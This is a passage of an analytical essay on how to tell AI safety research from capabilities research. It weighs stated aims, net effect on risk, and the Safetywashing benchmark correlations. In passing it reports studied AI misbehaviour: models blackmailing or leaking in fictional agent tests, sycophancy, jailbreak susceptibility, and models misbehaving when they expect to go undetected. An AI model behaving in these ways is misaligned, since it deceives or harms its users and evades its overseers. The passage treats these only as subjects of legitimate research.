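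Classifying projects by their stated goals removes most of the objection about biography, because a reader doesn't need to know anything about the researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends grounding a project in a "North Star", which is an intermediate goal towards AGI going well, and in a proxy task that gives empirical feedback on progress. One of its proxy tasks is to work out the hidden goal of a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately given some trait so that they can study it. Another is to stop emergent misalignment (bad behaviour that spreads well beyond what a model was trained on) without changing the training data. The paper also allows exploratory projects, which start from curiosity but still have to show results on a proxy task.

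Some curiosity-driven research has no such task. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a response to pragmatic interpretability, divides his lab's research goals into three groups. The first is adversarial and includes detecting when a model's output differs from what the model internally represents as true. The second is to expand human understanding in a world full of intelligent machines, and the third is to explore scientific questions such as what it means to think. Bau defends the third even where there is no practical reason to pursue it, comparing it to Galileo turning his telescope from ships to the sky. When a reader objected that Galileo was not idle and hoped to shed light on the great debates of his time, Bau agreed and revised the essay.

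If we go by stated goals, Bau's first group is safety research and his third is Kokotajlo's basic science. The third includes Meng and colleagues' 2022 work on locating and editing facts inside a GPT model, which would very likely fall under interpretability in a list of topics. The second group, which Bau considers the most important, is harder to place. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count users' over-reliance on AI as a harm, so work to stop AI from making people stupid could qualify as safety research. Teaching people things that only an AI has discovered looks more like promoting human flourishing, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out. So Ngo's objection about curiosity still applies to projects that state no further goal, but it is weaker for the rest.

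Classifying research by the organisation's purpose can bring some of that basic science back in. A funder might support a study of how models represent facts because it expects to need the results for detecting deception, and the study would count as safety research whatever the researchers intended. But the same kind of research could get different labels at different organisations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is developing ways to steer model training and sees interpretability as an opportunity to "completely reimagine the way we build AI". Someone classifying its work by purpose would have to decide whether gaining better control over models and finding a new way to make them are one aim or two.

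The objection about grants also depends on which sense of "aim" is meant. If a funder goes by stated goals, applicants have to write the right proposal instead of professing the right beliefs. This is an improvement because a proposal can commit them to something specific, such as a proxy task, and the funder can later check whether they worked on it. Organisational purpose doesn't help a funder choose between applications, because if work counts as safety research when a safety fund pays for it, every grant the fund makes will qualify. This sense is more useful to an outsider looking at a company's spending, who can ask what the company did with the results.

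The training run is the hardest case to classify, and the company's stated goal doesn't settle it. The company can write "to study alignment in a frontier model" at the top of the plan, and may mean it. Organisational purpose is a better guide, provided it includes how the company uses the model. If the company also sells access to the model and uses it to build the next one, alignment was at most one of the reasons for paying for the run.

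Classifying research by its aim only works if we consider the purpose of the particular run, not that of the company as a whole. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop AI progress but people can steer it, including by changing the order in which things are built. A company whose leaders believe this could sincerely describe almost everything it does, including training its strongest models, as part of that steering.

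## The argument for classifying research by its effect on risk

Training a stronger model increases what AI can do, even if everyone involved meant to improve safety. Under the differential-impact criterion, that increase counts against the work. Anyone applying the criterion can ignore motives but has to estimate how much risk a project removes and how much it adds.

### From whole technologies to single projects

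The idea started as advice about technologies in general. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably can't stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating nanoscale robot could be terminal. But people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order, so he recommended *differential technological development*, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He classed developments that help attack and defence equally as "neutral" for security, unless a responsible country made them.

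Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because he thought it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the arrival of defences against them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a policy of the same name that would instead delay advanced AI and other risky technologies while funding safety research. So people can accept the principle and still disagree about which technologies to speed up.

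In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg emphasizes relative timing. He looks for technologies that make a risky one safer, defend against it or replace it, such as locks on nuclear weapons, seat belts and clean energy. For AI, he wants a method of ensuring safety in place before very powerful systems exist. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) suggest that similar reasoning could inform government research funding, regulation and philanthropy.

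*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats favouring protective technologies as a grand challenge, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on such technologies, because they would have to work well enough in every relevant domain. A project can reduce risk, and so count as safety research by this criterion, while leaving most of the danger in place.

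A funder can support vaccines without supporting pathogens, but in machine learning, a change that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, adapted Bostrom's principle to this problem. They imagine a researcher who wants to raise a model's score on a measure of safety. One new model improves only on safety. Another also becomes more capable in general, and this extra gain is a capabilities externality. Its effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

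Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example. Researchers can make a model more truthful by improving its accuracy, its calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right) or its honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They also worry that training models on users' preferences could improve general capabilities, because users prefer smarter models.

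They ask researchers to measure how their work affects both safety and capabilities, using benchmarks where possible, and to improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio. They advise more cautious researchers to try to avoid advancing capabilities at all, even as a side effect.

This advice weighs against training a frontier model in order to study alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't need new capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build stronger models. They also reject the argument that a company with the purest motives should race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that it could reliably keep a large lead, and they think that even if it could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

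### The questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a 15-question "x-risk sheet" (x-risk is short for existential risk) for authors to fill in about their own papers. Seven questions require written answers and eight are boxes to tick.

Under this approach, authors first explain how their work reduces existential risk. The effect can be indirect, such as improving a company's safety culture or lowering the cost of adding safety features. Hendrycks and Mazeika think requiring a direct link to a particular failure would exclude many real causes of accidents. Counting indirect effects is sensible, but it makes the safety benefit much harder to estimate.

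Authors also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life. They then tick boxes for possible weaknesses, such as fragile results or dependence on human reliability. One box is for methods that strongly trade off against capability or economic value, because companies under competitive pressure may not adopt them.

The next part covers the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, then argue against themselves by naming a way it could hasten capabilities or existential risks. They tick a box if the work:

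- advances a task that capabilities researchers usually study
- helps with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness
- concerns a skill that general cognitive ability predicts well in people
- advances safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities or the study of AI

The sheet ends with space for anything else. No single answer is decisive, and there is no score to add up.

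Hendrycks and Mazeika completed sheets for five papers, two of which they had co-written. One of the other three introduced a form of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs designed to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and raises training costs. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite these drawbacks as evidence that the method improves the balance between safety and capabilities, but they also tick the box for competitive pressure. A method that makes models worse at ordinary tasks does little to advance capabilities, but companies may not use it.

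Other authors have used the sheet, including Hou and Green (2023), who put their completed copy in an appendix to *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*. The paper has no new model or experiment. Hou and Green argue that aligning AI with human values also requires aligning the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world with one another, and they apply this argument to social media moderation.

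They write that the paper reduces risk mainly in a diffuse way, by helping people who design other solutions to fit them to all four levels. They describe a future in which developers build an artificial general intelligence around one country's values, and it causes significant harm because those values conflict with another country's. They say the framework encourages anyone improving capabilities to consider safety in its social context first. They concede that bad actors could use the framework to create conflicts between AI systems, but they think such people already know how. They conclude that the work "promotes safety more than hindering it".

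The paper clearly contributes very little to capability. Whether it removes any risk is much less certain, because somebody would have to design an AI system or policy differently after reading it, and Hou and Green don't estimate how likely that is.

Hou and Green also ticked the box for advancing safety along with capabilities or the study of AI, without explaining why. Perhaps they meant that their paper contributes to the study of AI. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's template comes with all eight boxes already ticked, so they may just not have unticked this one. The exercise was useful because it made them think about misuse, but another reader still couldn't work out the paper's net effect on risk from their answers.

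### Three different tests

Hendrycks and Mazeika variously ask researchers to improve safety more than capabilities, to improve the ratio between them and to show a reduction in total risk. These are different tests, and a project can pass one and fail another:

- *The gain test:* the project's safety gain is larger than its capability gain.
- *The ratio test:* the project produces more safety per unit of capability than the field ordinarily does.
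- *The net-risk test:* the project removes more risk than it adds.

Only the net-risk test matches the differential-impact criterion. To apply the test, someone has to decide how much risk a unit of capability adds. Let *s* be a project's safety gain and *c* its capability gain, and let one unit of safety remove one unit of risk. If each unit of capability adds *k* units of risk, the project reduces risk by *s* − *kc*, or increases it if that value is negative.

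Suppose project A adds 10 units of safety and 4 of capability, while project B adds 3 units of safety and 0.5 of capability.

| Risk added per unit of capability (*k*) | Effect of project A | Effect of project B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk falls by 6 | Risk falls by 2.5 |
| 2 | Risk falls by 2 | Risk falls by 2 |
| 3 | Risk rises by 2 | Risk falls by 1.5 |

Both projects pass the gain test in every row, including the one where A makes the world more dangerous. The test also requires safety and capability to be measured on the same scale. If a project adds ten points on a robustness benchmark and four on a reasoning benchmark, there is no obvious sense in which the robustness gain is larger.

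Project A produces 2.5 units of safety per unit of capability, and B produces 6. If the field's ordinary ratio is 4, only B passes the ratio test. But if *k* is 1, A reduces risk by more than twice as much as B, so a funder who relied on the ratio would reject the more useful project. The ratio also ignores size, since a project with a hundredth of B's effect on both safety and capability would have the same ratio.

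A project can improve the field's overall ratio of safety to capability and still raise risk. Suppose everyone else's work adds 100 units of safety and 100 of capability. Project A brings the totals to 110 and 104, which is a better ratio. But if *k* is 3, meaning that it takes three units of safety to offset the risk from one unit of capability, A raises risk by 2.

A project's ratio does show how large *k* can be before the project stops reducing risk. The limit is 2.5 for A and 6 for B, so someone who is very unsure about *k* has a reason to prefer B. If a project has no capabilities externalities, *c* is zero and the value of *k* doesn't matter. This is probably the best argument for Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious advice, though following it would mean giving up A even if *k* turned out to be 1.

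*k* may also change over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delaying AI by another year might reduce total risk, but that delaying it by centuries probably wouldn't be wise. Alignment research would eventually have diminishing returns, and each further year would bring some chance that another dangerous technology arrived first. At that point, speeding up AI could reduce risk overall, making *k* negative. Bostrom's 2002 case for early superintelligence also implies a negative *k*, at least for the capabilities that bring it closer. Researchers who assume different values of *k* could therefore disagree about whether a project counts as safety research, even if they agree on every benchmark result.

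### Ngo's objections

Ngo gives three reasons for not sorting research by its impact, the first being that effects are hard to foresee. Great research often links ideas from different subfields, and the links may appear only as the work proceeds. Physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects big breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to have many uses too. If so, the most important interpretability research may also be the hardest to classify by its effects.

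Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. People who think alignment is very difficult are more likely to see most existing safety research as useless or harmful, as the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, has defended work on learning from human feedback and on language-model agents. Better measurements of capability wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides expect different dangers and so disagree about *s* and *k*.

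Ngo's remaining objection is that, for people worried about artificial general intelligence, most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He calls it applications research, because it improves performance in fairly narrow domains and is unlikely to generalise far. He thinks there is so much of it that some widely quoted comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers are very misleading. This is a good objection to dividing all research into two categories, but a weaker one to the net-risk test, which allows a third category for projects with little effect on either safety or capability.

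### Ngo's two axes

Ngo built his alternative, the table of research types, around two features he expects useful alignment research to have. One is a focus on worst-case behaviour. Most machine-learning researchers try to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and occur mostly when a model predicts that it won't be detected. He compares this with cybersecurity. Ideally, every software engineer would build secure systems by default, but in practice this takes different skills and usually doesn't happen unless it is a team's main priority.

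The other feature is a scientific approach, which aims mainly to understand how things work, whereas engineering aims mainly to make them work. Ngo thinks this distinction alone is too broad, since a scientific understanding of optimisers, the procedures that train networks, would mostly help people design better optimisers. He therefore favours research on a model's cognition over research on its behaviour. He compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, when many researchers described behaviour and avoided claims about what went on in the mind. He doubts that anyone can use past behaviour alone to reliably predict how a very intelligent system will act in new situations.

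The closer work is to the table's worst-case, cognitive corner, the more it counts as alignment research. In reply to a comment, Ngo agreed that a piece of work's place in the table should also depend on how feasible the research is.

A reader can usually place a paper in this table without estimating *s*, *c* or *k*, and before anyone knows the results. But Ngo chose the axes because he expects work near one corner to prevent more harm, so the table is also a forecast about effects, made for kinds of research instead of for each project. If he is wrong about where the danger lies, he will misclassify whole kinds of research.

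Agent foundations is a good test of that forecast. It is Ngo's central example of alignment research, but Hendrycks and Mazeika have little confidence in abstract attempts to make advanced AI completely safe. They expect researchers who lack quick feedback from experiments to miss crucial variables and keep working on ideas that fail. They do think philosophical work can clarify goals and reveal future problems, and one of their five completed sheets is for a theoretical paper on power-seeking. If they are right about the more ambitious theories, much of the work in Ngo's alignment corner adds little to capabilities but also does little to reduce risk.

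Another difficulty is that understanding a network's cognition could help people build stronger networks. A defender of the table could answer that average-case engineering is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment, so research on cognition could be the better choice even if it helps with both. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on relative effects, which Ngo hoped to avoid estimating case by case.

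### When a rough forecast is enough

Supporters of the differential-impact criterion can reply that people don't need precise forecasts to classify clear cases. Sandberg makes this argument about technology in general, after describing some striking failures of foresight. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no reason to stop Pyotr Ufimtsev from publishing his research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg still thinks it is fairly obvious that solar power is roughly good and that a new long-lived environmental toxin is roughly bad.

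Suppose *k* is 1 and every estimate of safety and capability for the invented projects could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In the worst case, project B adds 1.5 units of safety and 1 of capability, so it still reduces risk. Project A might add only 5 units of safety and as many as 8 of capability, which would raise risk by 3. A funder could therefore confidently label B as safety research, but not A. If *k* might be as high as 3, the funder couldn't be confident about B either.

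Sandberg expects forecasts to be better when the danger comes from a technology's defining features, when progress is incremental or when the technology spreads slowly. He expects them to be worst for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, good and bad. This is a serious limitation for AI. The effect on risk may be easy to forecast for a filter that blocks requests for help with a particular pathogen, but it almost certainly isn't for a new theory of how networks learn.

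Who makes the forecast also matters. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of many well-meaning people can take an action that affects everybody. Even if the action is harmful on balance, someone may overestimate its value and go ahead. The same could happen if each research team assessed its own net effect, because the teams with the most optimistic estimates would be the most likely to proceed with harmful projects. Having many independent judges helps beneficial projects, since only one funder has to recognise a project's value.

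### What would have happened anyway

A project's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Bostrom later suggested that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless technological development effectively stops. If so, a capabilities result mostly makes a capability arrive sooner. A training method that rivals would have found three months later adds three months of progress, and *c* should count only those three months.

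Hendrycks and Mazeika use this kind of reasoning in their sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. In the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributes to capabilities research, but they leave the box for efficiency and other general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speedups and the marginal impact was low. This seems fair for a minor software change, although they were judging their own paper.

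Researchers have to apply the same reasoning to safety gains. Suppose *k* is 3 and rivals would soon have produced half of project A's capability gain anyway. If we count only the other half, A reduces risk by 4 instead of raising it by 2. But if other researchers would also have produced half of its safety gain, A raises risk by 1. Someone who wants the safety label can discount the harm but not the benefit, and an outsider would find it hard to prove them wrong.

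A company training a frontier model can argue that its own run adds little risk because its rivals would soon have built something similar. Hendrycks and Mazeika can't easily dismiss this premise, because they tell safety researchers to wait for stronger models, which also assumes that the rest of the field will keep advancing capabilities. But if ten companies are about to make the same advance, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would barely delay it. If all ten stopped together, they might delay it by years, and adding up ten separate estimates of almost no harm would miss that effect.

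## Benchmark experiments that try to separate safety from capability

Nobody can measure a project's future effect on risk, but researchers can already test whether the models that do best on safety benchmarks are just the most capable ones. If they are, a company can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for dozens of models and a wide range of common safety benchmarks.

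Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in a short forum post titled *Safetywashing*. He applied it to people who present themselves or their projects as better for alignment than they are. He thought greenwashing often does some good, and that some of the people who do it sincerely care. Ren and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for presenting capability advances as safety advances. They think companies do this for public relations and researchers to win grants. They also describe "safety by association", where people treat ordinary capabilities work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

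A reader of *beware safety washing*, another forum post, objected to the analogy with greenwashing because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Ren and colleagues' method doesn't identify the correct approach, but it gives outsiders something to measure.

### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The study covers 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models without that training. Ren and colleagues first collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

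Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. A model's capabilities score is *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂, where *z*ⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, because models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others. Scores for chat models ran from −7.56 to 4.85, but they only compare models within the set.

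Finally, they reversed the scores on some safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each safety benchmark and the capabilities score. Spearman's correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

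Suppose there are five models, ranked from 1 (least capable) to 5 (most capable), and two invented safety benchmarks. With five models, the formula reduces to 1 − Σ*d*²/20.

| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Σ*d*² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rank, first benchmark | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Safety rank, second benchmark | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 26 | −0.3 |

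On the first benchmark, four of the five models have a safety rank one place away from their capability rank, so the two rankings nearly agree. On the second, the most capable model is the second least safe. But five models are too few to conclude much. Of the 120 possible safety rankings, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8, so random safety scores would agree with capability at least this closely about one time in 15.

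Having 26 models helps, but half of the chat models come from the Llama and Qwen families. Models in a family tend to share data and training methods, so these 26 provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. The first benchmark would still give 0.8 if all five safety scores were within one point of each other. Ren and colleagues therefore also consider the slope, which is how much the safety score rises as capability rises. They think a benchmark is most useful for safetywashing when both are high.

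### The results by area

These are the main results for chat models, which Ren and colleagues reported as percentages:

| Area | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench 0.79; Chatbot Arena 0.62 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS 0.82; MACHIAVELLI −0.50; sycophancy −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions) −0.37; CrowS-Pairs 0.29; Discrim-Eval 0.33 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA 0.81 |
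| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people can't fully judge) | GPQA 0.78; QuALITY 0.89 |
| Calibration, against accuracy on one knowledge test | Brier score 0.96; root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error 0.20 |
| Robustness to altered or misleading text | ANLI 0.82; AdvGLUE 0.66; AdvGLUE++ 0.46 |
| Robustness to jailbreaks | Human-written −0.31; two automated attacks −0.43 and −0.28 |
| Misuse (lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks) | Biology −0.88; chemistry −0.81; cybersecurity −0.86 |

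Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers could estimate training compute for 21 of the 26 chat models, and the safety benchmarks' correlations with compute were mostly similar to their correlations with capability.

They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks track general capability closely. In the table, 10 of the 22 measures are above 0.40. This share applies only to the benchmarks they chose to test and can't be extended to safety research as a whole. They left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden "trojan" behaviour because these areas had no well-established benchmarks.

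In some areas, benchmarks differ in how they relate to capability. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. They did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures how a model behaves in text adventure games, and on the sycophancy test, which measures whether a model repeats the user's preferred answer. This suggests that moral knowledge improves with capability while good behaviour may not, but Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that the pattern holds for other benchmarks.

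They also argue that verbal reasoning is a poor guide to these correlations. For most areas, they list plausible arguments for and against working on the area, then show that the measured correlations differ even between benchmarks within it. The lists show that people can argue either side, but the study didn't test whether experts predict the correlations badly. That would require asking experts for predictions before they saw the results.

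### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Two measures of calibration can give different results for the same models. Suppose one model is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% right, while another is 95% confident and gets 95% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their RMS calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero. The Brier score (lower is better) adds a term equal to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right. That term is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.05 for the second, so the second model scores better only because it is more accurate.

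A company could therefore train a more accurate model, report a better Brier score and claim progress on calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can still be good for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. Their preferred measure isn't entirely independent of accuracy either, with a correlation of 0.20 on one dataset and 0.39 and 0.48 on two others.

TruthfulQA results call for similar caution. When models chose from listed answers, their scores had a correlation of 0.81 with capability. When they wrote their own answers and another model judged only whether these were true, the correlation was 0.33. A model that always replies "I have no comment" says nothing false, but most people wouldn't call it an advance in truthfulness. When the score also took account of how informative the answers were, the correlation rose to 0.73.

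The BBQ bias benchmark has ambiguous questions and a companion set with enough context to settle the answer. The companion set had a correlation of 0.77. Its creators had clearly presented it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that a benchmark's instructions don't prevent misuse.

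A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can also depend on which models are tested. Ren and colleagues say their results generally don't change much between chat and base models, but some did. The correlation for resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.31 among chat models and −0.79 among base models, and for the ambiguous BBQ questions it was −0.37 among chat models and 0.31 among base models.

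### A definition based on the correlations

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, in machine learning, as a set of clearly delineated research goals that are "empirically separable" from generic advances in capability. This definition classifies work by topic and uses an experiment to decide which topics count. Anyone with the benchmark scores can repeat the calculation without forecasting a project's consequences or estimating how much risk a unit of capability adds.

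Its results also differ quite a lot from the lists people use to count papers. Alignment training is one of the largest categories in the 2026 conference counts, but Ren and colleagues consider alignment benchmarks based on human preferences very similar to capability benchmarks. They say much the same about scalable oversight.

The reasoning is that companies will keep using more compute, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve by default. On this view, it would even be a success if a new technique made robustness improve with scale, because researchers could then move on to something else. An area could therefore stop counting as safety research because safety researchers had succeeded in it. Reclassifying it may make sense for someone choosing a new project, but a historian would probably still call the original work safety research.

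The misuse results don't fit the definition well. The benchmark tests hazardous knowledge and reverses the score, so more capable models score as less safe. Ren and colleagues reasonably say that companies can't easily use it for safetywashing. But with a correlation of −0.88, the score is still closely tied to capability. A developer could improve it by training a worse model, which would contribute little to safety. Removing hazardous knowledge is useful when the model keeps most of its other abilities, and a correlation across models doesn't show whether a method can do that.

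### What a correlation across models leaves out

Models differ in size, data and training all at once, so the correlation doesn't show what any one project caused. Suppose a company invents a method that makes models more honest but not more capable, and uses it only on its three largest models. Honesty would then appear to rise with capability, and by Ren and colleagues' test it would look less like a safety topic, even though the method did nothing for capability.

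A safety property can also matter even if it improves with scale. If larger models would fix a dangerous fault in three years, a method that fixes it now prevents three years of accidents. Ren and colleagues have a good argument that the next safety researcher should work on something else, since companies will build larger models anyway. But that argument is about priorities, and it doesn't show that work on the fault falls outside safety research.

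The benchmark may also miss the alignment failures that worry people. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if dangerous edge cases in alignment persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't meaningfully capture them. In that case, MT-Bench's high correlation with capability is a reason to build a better test of alignment, and only weak evidence that alignment itself comes with capability.

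Scalable oversight has a similar problem. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions intended for studying how people can get truthful answers from systems that know more than they do. The correlation of 0.78 is for the models' own scores on the questions. Nobody should therefore present a high GPQA score as a safety result, but the correlation doesn't measure how well a supervision method works. Ren and colleagues reply that many of these methods have in practice been ways to improve question answering, which may be true but needs to be checked by testing the methods.

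Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability doesn't necessarily indicate a safety benchmark's quality. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero and would be worthless. They also found that scores on MACHIAVELLI varied little between models, which makes its ranking less informative.

### Newer models and tests of agents

All the correlations in the 2024 study come from models that are now old. Ren and colleagues tested open language models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, and in an appendix they added GPT-4o, which was clearly more capable than the rest. They suspect that ANLI, a text robustness test, measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but no longer does. Other benchmarks in their table could have changed in the same way since.

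Several later studies address related questions about agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety benchmark.

More capable models were better at completing retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When Wang and colleagues extended the two safety tests to about 40 models, the correlations became −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, but the changes were too uncertain to say whether the relationships differed. These results fit the 2024 finding that the relation between safety and capability depends heavily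 on the test, but they aren't a replication because the benchmarks and the measure of capability are different.

Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from a small set of models can be misleading. At first they found what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

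AgentHarm and R-Judge can give very different impressions of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, meaning it completed the least of the harmful tasks. But on R-Judge, where models judge records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well.

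Other results for agents are mixed. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers over long tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, although the comparison left out runs that failed to execute. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests that some results of this kind are to be expected because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

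Wang and colleagues also tried to adjust for capability statistically, by removing the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted and comparing what was left. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test were still correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. Some agreement is unsurprising because both measure willingness to help with harmful requests, but the correlation suggests that they measure something MMLU and GPQA don't. Models of similar capability from different developers also differed in safety. Perhaps some developers train their models more carefully, but these comparisons can't show which choices made the difference.

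### Testing one method at the same capability

A controlled comparison can show what a particular method does. Researchers train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the method is used, and test both for safety and capability. Training results vary by chance, so researchers should ideally repeat the comparison several times.

In one example, Hendrycks and Mazeika plot each model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, against its performance at detecting anomalies. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better. A method that only improves accuracy may therefore raise the detection score without making the model safer than it would have been by default. They say a method can also improve detection without a substantial gain in general capability.

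In an example with invented numbers, ordinary models gain one point on detection for each point they gain on accuracy. The starting model scores 70 on accuracy and 60 on detection, and researchers try three methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Detection | Detection expected at that accuracy | Extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Larger model | 75 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| New detector | 70 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
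| New training method | 75 | 70 | 65 | 5 |

The larger model and the new detector both raise detection by five points, but the larger model does no better than its accuracy predicts, while the detector adds five points at the same accuracy. A company that published only the detection scores could present the two as equal advances in safety. The new training method has the largest raw gain, ten points, but half of it comes with greater accuracy. Whether that method reduces risk overall depends on how dangerous the extra capability is, which neither benchmark measures.

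The plot also shows a problem with judging a whole research area by a correlation. Anomaly detection performance rises with accuracy among ordinary models, so it might well fail Ren and colleagues' test, yet researchers can still improve it separately. "Empirically separable" could mean that safety and capability don't rise together across existing models, or that researchers can improve safety without improving capability. The second meaning is closer to what a funder wants to know about a project.

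Ren and colleagues are sceptical about relying on researchers to hold capability fixed, and would rather have benchmarks that control for it by design, as RMS calibration error largely does. Early research on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted towards ones that didn't. Their advice is good for public leaderboards, where nobody can make every developer run a careful comparison. But a funder or regulator judging one project can require that comparison before calling it safety research.

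A controlled comparison can still mislead. Researchers who want the safety label could choose a weak starting model, or a capability test that doesn't detect the improvement they made. A method might also leave accuracy unchanged but halve the cost of training, and a company could spend the savings on a larger model. Researchers would notice this only if they compared costs as well as scores.

The comparison is also harder for outsiders to check. They can calculate correlations from published scores, but to verify a company's claim about a method, they need access to both versions of the model or a trusted evaluator with that access. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, but the cost is much lower for methods that developers apply near the end of training, because both versions can share the earlier training.

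## Case histories in which the three criteria disagree

Case histories can help show what other researchers and companies do with a method, whereas comparing two versions of a model can show only what the method does to that model. But claims that one piece of work influenced another must be kept separate from claims about what would have happened without it. Citations, adoption and developers' own statements can support the first kind of claim. The second kind is conjecture, even when it comes from the people who did the work. Applying the differential-impact criterion requires both kinds of claim.

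### Human-feedback training

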